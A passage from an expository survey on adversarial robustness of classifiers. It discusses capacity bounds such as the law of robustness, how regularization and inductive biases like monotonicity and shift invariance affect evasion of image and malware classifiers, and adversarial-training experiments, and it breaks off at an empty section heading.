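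The first construction also provides little evidence about capacity in the strict sense. Round-then-sum classifiers have the same number of weights as linear ones, and their VC dimension is no higher, because the rounding is a fixed step applied before the weights. They succeed because they compute a more suitable kind of function.

### The capacity to fit whole neighbourhoods

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, compare the capacity, measured by VC dimension, needed for ordinary and robust fitting. Both must be possible for any *n* inputs with *d* features each, all more than 2*r* apart, and for any labels. For ordinary fitting, the model class must contain a function that labels all *n* inputs correctly. For robust fitting, the function must also give the correct label everywhere within distance *r* of each input.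 Some neural networks can do the first with a VC dimension of at most order *n* log *n*, while Gao and colleagues prove that the second requires at least order *nd*.

The factor *d* comes from a short geometric argument. If *d* points lie at distance *r*/√*d* from a common centre, one along each coordinate axis, then however they are labelled + and −, there are two balls of radius *r* that don't touch, one containing all the + points and the other all the − points. A class capable of robust fitting must be able to label one ball + and the other −, so it can give the *d* points any labels using only two of its *n* inputs. With *n*/2 such groups placed far apart, it can label *nd*/2 points in every possible way. For 100,000 inputs with 1,000 features, the VC dimension is therefore at least 50 million, while *n* log *n* is about 1.2 million.

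The gap is large, but it describes a worst case. The model class must handle every labelling of every arrangement of separated inputs, whereas a developer has only one dataset, usually with labels that follow some pattern. The result also concerns fitting the training data, and Gao and colleagues note that in experiments, extra capacity lowers robust error much more on the training set than on new inputs.

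### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the trade-off from this all-or-nothing requirement to every degree of smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest value of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| / ‖*x* − *x′*‖ over all pairs of inputs. It is the steepest slope anywhere in the function. Suppose that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ², meaning variation that the inputs cannot explain. With high probability, every function *f* in a class with *p* parameters then satisfies

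$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\kappa \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where κ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level, and the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithms. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and small changes to them must change the function only slightly. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it.

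The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data, and random labels of +1 and −1. If the function has Lipschitz constant *L*, isoperimetry prevents it from being near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. One of these two sets of inputs must have probability below roughly exp(−*d*/*L*²), so the chance that the function fits all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A class with *p* parameters contains roughly exp(*p*) functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(*p* − *nd*/*L*²), which is tiny unless *L* is at least of order √(*nd*/*p*).

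With *n* = 100,000 examples, *d* = 1,000 features and *p* = 1,000,000 parameters, *nd*/*p* is 100 and the Lipschitz constant must be about 10, up to constants. Halving it takes four times as many parameters. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, needs *p* = *nd*, or 100 million parameters, whereas about 100,000 would be enough just to fit the labels. Two random inputs on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, but with a slope of 10 at the steepest place, a change of length 0.2 there could turn an output of −1 into +1.

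The value of 10 shows how the quantities scale and is not a guaranteed minimum. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. It multiplies the square root by κ/512 and adds a logarithmic factor to *p*. For Gaussian inputs, the minimum slope it guarantees in this example is less than 0.02. Peter didn't try to optimize the constants, so the true minimum may be much higher.

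Bubeck and Sellke also show that about *nd* parameters are enough. Their function puts a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training point, whose height equals that point's label. Storing the points and labels takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers, or 100.1 million in the example. The function fits the training data smoothly but doesn't generalize, because a new input on the sphere is about 1.4 away from nearly all the training points, so it falls outside the bumps and the function returns zero.

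For real images, the right value of *d* is unclear, because pixels vary together and the effective dimension is much smaller than the number of pixels. For MNIST's training images, *nd* is 47 million if every pixel counts. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and estimated that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. That is somewhat more than the 200,000 to 3 million in the robust networks Madry and colleagues had trained. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion, when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They call this exercise highly speculative. The MNIST comparison also mixes norms, since the law uses ℓ₂ and the experiments used ℓ∞.

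### Extensions and limits of the law

The restriction on the size of the parameters is necessary in general. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that can fit most of a set of random labels fairly smoothly, because the value of that parameter, which can be enormous, selects one function from a huge built-in list. The restriction is unnecessary for two-layer networks, at least those with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that such a network with *m* hidden units needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(*n*/*m*), up to one logarithmic factor, whatever the size of its weights. A smooth fit therefore takes roughly one hidden unit per training example. A sharper version of the result replaces the number of units with the number of distinct places where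 the function bends, so redundant units don't count.

Peter also showed that the law still holds, with some extra requirements on the amount of data, when the inputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution or when each input depends on the one before.

The Lipschitz constant is a doubtful measure of a classifier's robustness. It describes the steepest place in the function, which may be far from any real input, and like the input gradient it depends on the scale of the scores. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Its result applies to a classifier that fits the training labels better than any function in its class could fit the underlying distribution. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, the average distance for such a classifier is at most of order √(*p*/(*nd*)), where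 *p* is now the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. In the running example that is about 0.1, again up to constants. A large average distance therefore still requires *p* of order *nd*. This supports the second position more strongly than the original law does, because the average is taken over the inputs that the classifier will receive. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance also grew with network width.

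The factor *d* depends on the geometry of the data, though. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved a weaker bound for general distributions and concluded that on the order of *n* parameters, with no factor of *d*, may be enough for a robust fit. The capacity needed for robustness on real data therefore depends on whether the data are spread out in the way that isoperimetry requires, and can't be inferred from the number of pixels alone.

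Even where the law holds, having as many parameters as it requires doesn't guarantee that a model is robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified kinds of neural network. The first kind, which has random hidden weights and trains only the output layer, remained non-robust however many parameters it had. The second kind approximates a network that stays close to its initial weights, and some versions of it became robust once *p* reached order *nd*.

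### Models that leave the noise unfitted

The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1 and 10% of them are flipped at random. The average label at a truly positive input is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the noise variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A model that outputs 0.8 for positive inputs and −0.8 for negative ones has a mean squared error of about 0.36, so the law doesn't limit how smooth or small it can be. A model that reproduces every label, including the flipped ones, has zero error, and the law applies to it with κ = 0.36.

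Strong regularization or early stopping can keep a model from fitting the data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a possible way around the law and cite experiments that support it. Compressing the model after training does not avoid the law. If a developer distils a large robust network into a small one that still fits below the noise level, the small network is subject to nearly the same bound as any other network of its size.

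The law is thus closer to Sanyal and colleagues' argument about memorized errors than the two positions would suggest. In both, fitting wrong labels makes robustness require a larger model or makes it impossible. They differ on whether more capacity can help because they assume different data. No number of parameters will help when a mislabelled example lies within the attacker's reach of correctly labelled inputs, but when the examples are far apart, as on a high-dimensional sphere, a large enough model can confine each wrong label to a small region.

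A simple model that doesn't fit the noise may still be easy to attack. Linear classifiers usually can't fit random labels when the examples greatly outnumber the features, so the law doesn't apply to them, but Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of attacked images. Even without noise in the labels, many small changes can add up to an error. Whether they do depends on the number of features and on how much evidence each one carries compared with the attacker's budget, as Nakkiran's first construction makes explicit.

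The capacity that Gao and colleagues require for robust fitting also has a drawback when the attacker can alter the training data, because a model class that can fit any labels robustly can fit the attacker's labels robustly too. If a developer trains such a model until it fits every example and its neighbourhood, the model will give the attacker's label to the whole neighbourhood of each poisoned example.

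## The view that the kind of bias matters more than the amount

On the third view, a built-in assumption protects a model only if it fits the changes the attacker can make. The same assumption can be useless or even harmful against a different attacker. Two linear models with 100 features each can illustrate this. The first puts a weight of 1 on a single feature and ignores the other 99. The second puts a weight of 0.1 on every feature. Both weight vectors have an ℓ₂ norm of 1, so weight decay treats them as equally simple.

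| Model | ℓ₂ norm of the weights | Largest change in score if every feature may move by 0.1 | Largest change in score if all changes may add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Which model is more robust depends on what changes the attacker can make. Suppose both models give an input a score of 0.5, and the attacker wants to push it below zero. An attacker who can change every feature slightly, for example by tinting a whole photograph, can fool only the second model. The first model can be fooled only by an attacker who can make one large change, such as a spammer who has to keep most of a message intact.

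### What a weight penalty assumes about the attacker

For support vector machines, the link between penalty and attacker is exact. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that training an SVM with a penalty on the size of its weights is the same problem as training it against a particular attacker. An SVM's loss on a training example is the amount by which the example's score falls short of 1 in the direction of its label. Imagine an attacker who moves each training input *xᵢ* by some δᵢ before the learner computes this loss, where the lengths of all the moves may add up to at most *c*. If no linear boundary classifies the whole training set correctly, then for every weight vector *w* and constant *b*

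$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c}\; \sum_{i} \big[1 - y_i(w^{\top}(x_i+\delta_i) + b)\big]_+ \;=\; \sum_{i} \big[1 - y_i(w^{\top}x_i + b)\big]_+ \;+\; c\,\|w\|_*$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero and ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures the attacker's moves.

The proof first shows that moving an input by δ lowers its score by at most ‖δ‖ ‖*w*‖_*, so the attacker cannot raise the total loss by more than *c*‖*w*‖_*. It then shows that the attacker can reach this limit by using the whole budget on one example that lies on the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Such an example always exists because no boundary separates the data. Its loss is already positive, so any further drop in its score raises its loss by the same amount. The two sides of the equation are therefore equal for every boundary, and the same boundary minimizes both.

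Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which attacker to defend against. An ℓ₁ penalty on the weights guards against someone who can change every feature a little, and an ℓ∞ penalty guards against someone who can concentrate the change on one feature. In the two-model example, the ℓ₁ penalty is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second, while the ℓ∞ penalty is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A developer who is worried about faint changes across a whole image but applies a strong ℓ∞ penalty will favour spread-out weights, which are most vulnerable to that attack.

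The theorem assumes an unusual attacker, who has a single budget for the whole training set. In evasion, the attacker normally gets a fresh budget ε for every input. The worst-case loss then has the term ε‖*w*‖_* inside each bracket, where it has no effect on examples with a wide enough margin, so Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to weight penalties doesn't apply to it. The equivalence shows which attacker a penalty is suited to, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy on attacked test inputs.

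### A score that additions cannot lower

Malware detection offers the best case for this view because the attacker's options are so lopsided. A malware author can easily add code that never runs or import functions that the program never uses. Taking things out is harder, because the malware needs them to work. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this asymmetry. A detector *f* is monotonic if

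$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every feature } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) \le f(x')$$

If an attacker can only raise feature values, no set of changes can turn a detected file into an undetected one, even if the attacker knows every parameter of the model.

A toy malware detector shows the benefit and the drawback of forbidding negative weights. It adds 1 for each suspicious feature, subtracts 0.5 for each typically harmless one, and flags a program that scores at least 2. Malware with three suspicious features scores 3, but its author can add three harmless features to lower the score to 1.5 and avoid detection. If the developer forbids negative weights, harmless features no longer lower the score, so the malware still scores 3 and is flagged. But the score of a legitimate backup tool with two suspicious features and four harmless ones rises from 0 to 2, so the detector flags it too.

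To apply the idea to Windows programs, Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They dropped features that an attacker could change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of eight categories. They also recoded some features. For example, an attacker can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a file but can't forge one, so the researchers set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing. This recoding lets a monotonic detector use evidence that a program is harmless, as long as the attacker can't fake that evidence.

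Over five test periods, the monotonic detector caught an average of 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector of the same type, which used all the features, caught 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the periods. Incer and colleagues call this gap the "cost of security", but it reflects both the monotonic constraint and the removal of about half the features.

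They recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging any file that either one flagged. One such combination caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false positives. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the permitted changes could not hide any of those files. The other 17% could still be altered to evade detection.

### From trees to networks

Incer and colleagues used 1,000 decision trees, but developers can impose the same constraint on a neural network by forbidding negative weights. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started with a network of this kind that fully resisted added features, then loosened the constraint to try to recover accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applied the idea to logs of what a program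 does as it runs, so that extra harmless-looking activity can't lower the program's malware score.

A network can easily lose this guarantee, because it has to hold at every step between the attacker's edit and the final score. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested a detector based on short byte sequences. Appending the 41 sequences most typical of harmless files let every malicious file evade the ordinary version, but the version with non-negative weights stopped the attack completely. Under the same constraint, MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, let 0.6% of files through, although the theory predicted none. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies showed that attackers could still evade the non-negative MalConv by appending content. The detector in *Mal2GCN*, a graph network with a classifier on top, became fully robust to added code only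 when both parts had non-negative weights.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the weakness of ordinary detectors to addition. Linear models and standard networks begin by summing a contribution from each feature, so enough harmless features can cancel the malicious ones. Their own detector, MalSets, runs each feature through a small network that outputs a list of values, and keeps only the largest value at each position *j* of the list. If *S* is the program's set of features and *o* the set that the attacker adds, then

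$$r_j(S \cup o) \;=\; \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\big) \;\ge\; r_j(S)$$

After taking the maximum, MalSets applies a final layer with non-negative weights. Without this constraint, a higher maximum could still lower the malware score.

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on Android apps from a collection of 224,965, using attacks that inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the five attacks evaded it, including one with full knowledge of the model. They also report state-of-the-art detection when there is no attack, which suggests that a monotonic detector need not lose 13 points. However, the older detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, while MalSets uses a text encoder to process the name of any feature. In the test period, 85% of the distinct feature names had never appeared in the training year, so the encoder may explain part of the gain.

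MalSets is also good evidence that the kind of bias can matter more than the amount of capacity. It is a neural network that can respond to each feature in complicated ways, yet adding features can never lower its score. A linear detector is far simpler, but an attacker can lower its score if even one of the features they can add has a negative weight.

A monotonic detector still can't flag a malicious program without also flagging any harmless program that has all its features, because the harmless program must score at least as high.

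### When the attacker can take things away

Monotonicity gives no protection against removal. If adding a feature can never lower the score, removing one can never raise it, so an attacker can delete features without making detection more likely. In the toy detector, a malware author who rewrites the program without two of its three suspicious features gets a score of 1, whether or not the detector allows negative weights. Microsoft likewise says that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

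The remaining protection depends on how hard it is for attackers to remove features. Incer and colleagues judged this to be hard for the features they kept, but they concede that a malware author who drops an imported function could probably find another way to do the same job. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or disguise features, but they exclude both tactics from their threat model. Their finding that no attack succeeded therefore applies only to attackers who add features. The guarantee also does not cover poisoning, since Incer and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the training data.

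*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any classifier that resists a given attacker can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. One such rewriting uses the robust classifier's own output as the new feature. The attacker can't lower that output for a detected file, so a detector that returns it unchanged is monotonic and equally robust.

This result supports the third view but also shows that, if every robust model counts as having the right bias, the view explains successes only after the fact. It becomes useful when a developer can list the attacker's possible changes in advance, as Incer and colleagues did for Windows programs. This is much harder for photographs, because an attacker can make a pixel darker as easily as lighter.

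### An invariance that helps the attacker

Shift invariance is one of the most successful assumptions in image recognition. An attacker who can only shift the image gains nothing against a fully invariant network, but the invariance can be a weakness if the attacker can change the pixels.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two images of *d* pixels each. One has a white dot (value 1) on a grey background (0), and the other has a black dot (−1) in the same place on the same background. An ordinary linear classifier can tell them apart using that pixel alone. Each image is then at an ℓ₂ distance of 1 from the boundary, so an attacker has to erase the dot to fool the classifier.

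A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give the right answer wherever the dot is, with shifts that wrap around the edges. Averaging a linear score over all shifts of an image gives a result that depends only on the sum of the pixels. The best such classifier therefore weights every pixel equally, and each image is only 1/√*d* from the boundary. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. An attacker can change the classifier's answer from white to black by darkening every pixel by just over 1/784, which nobody would notice and which leaves the white dot plainly visible.

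The damage depends on the norm, as it did for the two linear models at the start. The attacker has to lower the sum of the pixels by 1. Under ℓ₁, this takes a perturbation of size 1, the same as erasing the dot, so the invariance does no harm. Under ℓ₂, the attack needs a perturbation √*d* times smaller than erasing the dot does, and under ℓ∞, one *d* times smaller.

Singla and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, infinitely wide networks draw the same boundaries in this example as the linear classifiers do. The ordinary networks that they trained behaved as the theory predicts. They then looked for the effect on real images:

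- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, fully connected and shift-invariant networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more robust, especially under large budgets.
- On MNIST, they varied the invariance of a single design by changing how far the image wraps around its edges. With no wrapping, the network kept its answer after a random shift 18% of the time, and with the most wrapping 98% of the time. The more invariant versions were less robust.
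- On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network kept their answers after a shift about 30% to 35% of the time, against more than 75% for ResNets, a newer family of convolutional networks. The ResNets had higher clean accuracy, but lost it faster as the attack grew stronger.

The wrapping experiment is the most convincing because it changes little besides invariance, whereas AlexNet and a ResNet differ in many other ways. The attack was also fairly weak, with ten steps from one random starting point, so the true robust accuracies may be lower and the gaps between networks may be different.

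Singla and colleagues also found a case in which invariance helps. They made two artificial datasets with 2,000 features and measured how far, on average, an attacker had to move an input to fool each kind of network. These are the results with 50 training vectors per class:

| Training data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in random directions | 0.113 | 0.033 |
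| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

The shifted copies of a random vector point in up to 2,000 different directions, and the invariant network has to give them all the same label. A shifted wave is still a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so the invariance adds no new directions to the data. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that invariance hurts when it narrows the gap between the classes. If so, a developer choosing an invariance has to consider the data as well as the attacker.

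### When training prefers a fragile pattern

The bias towards simple functions that helps networks classify new data accurately can also make them easier to attack. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. A single cut-off value separates the classes along a simple feature, whereas a classifier needs several cut-offs for a complex feature because the classes alternate in bands.

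A classifier that used all *d* features would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many of them at once. The ℓ₂ change required grows like √*d*, so with 50 features it is roughly seven times the change needed to fool a classifier that relies on one. Large networks can represent a classifier that uses all the features, but Shah and colleagues proved for one simplified dataset that training doesn't produce it. In a trained network with one hidden layer, the weight on the simple feature is about √*d* times larger, ignoring logarithmic factors, than the weight on the equally predictive complex feature, even when the simple feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance.

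Shah and colleagues found the same preference for simple features in several kinds of network. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' ability to tell the classes apart to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. A lack of capacity or data can't explain this, because the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy without the simple one.

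In a version with real images, each input had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle always agreed, so either was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then looked for a single perturbation that would fool one of these networks on many images, and 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit.

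The usual remedies did not remove the preference for simple features. Adversarially trained networks combined several simple features, which somewhat increased the distance to the decision boundary, but they still ignored the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. The networks still used the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy.

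Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to expose the problem, and they only conjecture that it also affects ordinary data. Photographs rarely contain one feature that is both trivially simple and perfectly predictive. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that simplicity alone is not protective, because the networks had the capacity for a more robust solution and their bias led them away from it.

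Another bias of the same networks helps the defender. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, shows that deep networks tend strongly to ignore features that don't help distinguish the classes, and that adversarial training uses this tendency. An attacker therefore gains little by changing those features.

Ignoring a feature probably doesn't protect a model against poisoning, because an attacker who adds labelled examples can make that feature informative, as in Manoj and Blum's backdoors. If the trigger is also simple, a network's bias toward simple features may help it learn the backdoor. Shah and colleagues note that people who design backdoor attacks have already exploited networks' reliance on superficial patterns.

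### Random forests under two attackers

Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did badly against one attacker and well against another in the same study. Demontis and colleagues first tested forests of 30 trees on handwritten 8s and 9s, with an ℓ₂ budget that let the attacker alter nearly every pixel. Small changes were often enough to fool the forests. In one tree, a test led to "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to "9" otherwise. The attack changed the result from "9" to "8" by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 255 steps between black and white.

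The cause is how trees choose their thresholds. If a pixel is almost always black in one class and bright in the other, many thresholds separate the training images equally well, and the tree may use one right next to black. This tree's threshold fell between black and the next-darkest shade. Unlike SVM training, the tree's training method doesn't favor a threshold halfway between the classes.

The forests were much more robust on Android malware. Each feature records whether an app contains something, such as a particular permission, so the smallest possible change is adding a whole feature. The attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features. If a tree tests ten features to reach its answer and the attacker picks 30 at random, the chance that the tree tests any of those 30 is about 6%. By contrast, when the attacker alters nearly every pixel of an image, almost every tree tests at least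 one altered pixel.

Real attackers don't pick features at random, however. An attacker who knew the trees could choose the features that the most trees test, but Demontis and colleagues used only transfer attacks against the forests, because their gradient-based method doesn't work on trees. The forests' good results on malware may therefore partly reflect a poorly aimed attack. This caveat doesn't apply to their failure on digits, which a better attack could only have made worse.

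## Does simplifying a classifier make it harder to evade?

Two sets of experiments from 2017 to 2019 give good reason to regularize a classifier, but not to replace it with a smaller one. Demontis and colleagues trained weakly and strongly regularized versions of several classifiers and found the strongly regularized ones harder to evade. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that a neural network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. These results are compatible because the first experiments changed the regularization of models trained in the ordinary way, while the second changed the size of networks and had the largest effects when the networks were trained on attacked images.

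### More regularization within one algorithm

Demontis and colleagues first tested evasion on handwritten 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained every classifier on 5,900 images and attacked it using 1,000 others. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and an ℓ₂ budget that limited the total change to each image. A budget of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel white, or change all 784 pixels by 0.036 each, about nine of the 255 steps between black and white.

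They then added features to malicious Android apps to try to evade malware detectors trained on 30,000 apps. To compare the detectors fairly, they adjusted each one to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate apps.

They tested five algorithms. The linear SVM, logistic regression and the ridge classifier all draw a straight boundary and differ in the loss they minimize. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares each input with training examples and gives more weight to those nearby, so its boundary can curve. The fifth was a neural network with two hidden layers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against the weakly and strongly regularized versions of each.

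| Algorithm | Increase in regularization | Digits, budget 1 | Digits, budget 2 | Malware, 5 added features | Malware, 10 added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 10,000-fold | 96% → 19% | 100% → 79% | 98% → 27% | 100% → 56% |
| Logistic regression | 10-fold | 89% → 60% | 100% → 98% | 84% → 57% | 97% → 90% |
| Ridge classifier | 10-fold | 100% → 83% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 34% | 100% → 92% |
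| SVM with RBF kernel | 100-fold | 17% → 10% | 81% → 66% | 49% → 17% | 73% → 34% |
| Neural network | none → some | 34% → 19% | 90% → 76% | 57% → 36% | 82% → 66% |

On clean digits, all ten classifiers had error rates between 1% and 3%, so the attack accounts for almost all of these differences. Stronger regularization helped in every row, except where the ridge classifier failed completely either way. The reported significance levels imply that, at the smallest budgets in the table, the strongly regularized version of every algorithm did better in all ten repetitions.

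The consistency is convincing, but each algorithm had only two settings, and the ten repetitions used the same two settings on different splits of the same data. The gains are also hard to compare. On digits at a budget of 1, the linear SVM gained 77 percentage points and logistic regression gained 29, but the SVM's regularization also changed a thousand times more.

Stronger regularization meant that an attacker had to make larger changes to evade a classifier, but large enough changes still succeeded. In one example from Demontis and colleagues, the smallest change that made a linear SVM misclassify a digit had length 0.45 with weak regularization and 1.7 with strong regularization. When the attack could make changes of length up to 5, it fooled all ten classifiers on nearly every digit. In malware detection, the benefit of regularization also shrank as the attacker added more features.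 With 30 added features, the strongly regularized linear SVM missed 95% of the attacked apps.

### Linear and non-linear models

Demontis and colleagues also conclude that non-linear classifiers tend to be less vulnerable than linear ones, which counts against replacing a flexible model with a linear one. The table mostly supports this conclusion. At a budget of 1, the attack succeeded on 10% to 34% of digits against the non-linear models, and on 60% or more against five of the six linear ones.

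The exception is the strongly regularized linear SVM, at 19%. It did as well as the regularized neural network and clearly better than the unregularized one. On malware with five added features, the SVM and the regularized ridge classifier each beat both networks. Regularization strength can therefore matter more than whether a model's decision boundary is linear.

The comparison may also make the non-linear models look harder to evade than they are, because following the gradient leads to the most damaging change against a linear classifier but can get stuck at a local optimum when the boundary is curved. Demontis and colleagues reduced this problem by starting the attack on non-linear models from two different points, but a better search might still have succeeded more often.

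The strongly regularized SVM with an RBF kernel had the lowest error in every column that reports error under attack. It combines a flexible model class with a strong penalty, so it isn't clearly simple or complex. Demontis and colleagues define complexity broadly enough to include the number of neurons in a network, but both of their networks had the same number of neurons, so these tests provide little evidence about the effect of making a network smaller.

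### An attacker who cannot see the model

Demontis and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on the digits, using substitutes trained on 5,900 different images. They tried each substitute against twelve targets, the ten classifiers in the table and two random forests. These are the average error rates at a budget of 2:

| Substitute | Weak regularization | Strong regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
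| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

The strongly regularized model was the better substitute every time, even for attacking a complex target of the same kind. Digits altered to fool one weakly regularized linear SVM fooled another, trained on different images, 27% of the time, whereas digits altered to fool the strongly regularized version fooled the same target 80% of the time.

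This is because a weakly regularized model fits chance patterns in its training sample, and an attack that exploits those patterns doesn't work on a model trained on other data. A strongly regularized model mostly learns patterns that any sample would contain. The attacker doesn't need much data either, since attacks crafted on the strongly regularized linear SVM still caused an average error of 64% when this substitute was trained on a fifth of the images.

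The same effect reduces the benefit of regularizing the target. Against an attacker who could see the model, stronger regularization cut the linear SVM's error at a budget of 1 from 96% to 19%. When the attacker used the best of the ten substitutes, the error fell only from 28% to 14%. For the neural network, the error was 14% with or without regularization. In these tests, a weakly regularized model's irregularities partly protected it, as long as the attacker couldn't see them. Developers can't safely rely on this protection, because it disappears if the model leaks.

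### Larger networks and stronger training

Mądry and colleagues treat robust training as a contest. In the notation used earlier, the developer chooses the weights *w* to minimize the average loss after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(y,\, x+\delta,\, w)\Big]$$

They approximated the attacker's part with a multi-step attack that starts from a random point within the budget and follows the gradient. Restarting it from many different points produced different altered images but very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

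"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested the role of capacity on MNIST digits, starting with a very small convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. It then doubled all three numbers repeatedly, up to 16 times their original values. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

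The smallest networks learned to classify digits accurately from ordinary images. But when Mądry and colleagues trained them on images altered by the multi-step attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image. A network of the largest size, trained the same way, correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of those altered by the strongest attack tried.

One CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

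| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| One-step attack | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step attack | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Multi-step attack | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

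The type of training mattered far more than network size. With ordinary training, both networks failed almost completely under the multi-step attack, and widening the network raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points. Training on multi-step attacks raised it by more than 40 points at either size.

On CIFAR-10, the extra width mainly reduced how much clean accuracy the network lost when trained to resist attacks. Training against the multi-step attack lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the standard network but only 7.9 in the wide one. Under attack, the wide network was just 2.1 points more accurate. The claim that robustness needs much more capacity therefore rests mainly on the very small MNIST networks.

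The wide network fit the attacked training images much better than the standard network, with an average loss of 0.02 compared with 1.11. Mądry and colleagues report that it classified all of them correctly, yet it misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. At that size, the network had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, and the remaining problem was generalization. Gao and colleagues likewise observed that extra capacity helps much more on attacked training data than on new inputs.

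The networks trained on one-step attacks show that a weak test can make a network seem harder to evade than it is. The wide network classified images altered by the one-step attack more accurately than clean images, because the attack altered them in such a limited way that the network could learn to recognize the alterations. The multi-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Why small models can stop learning

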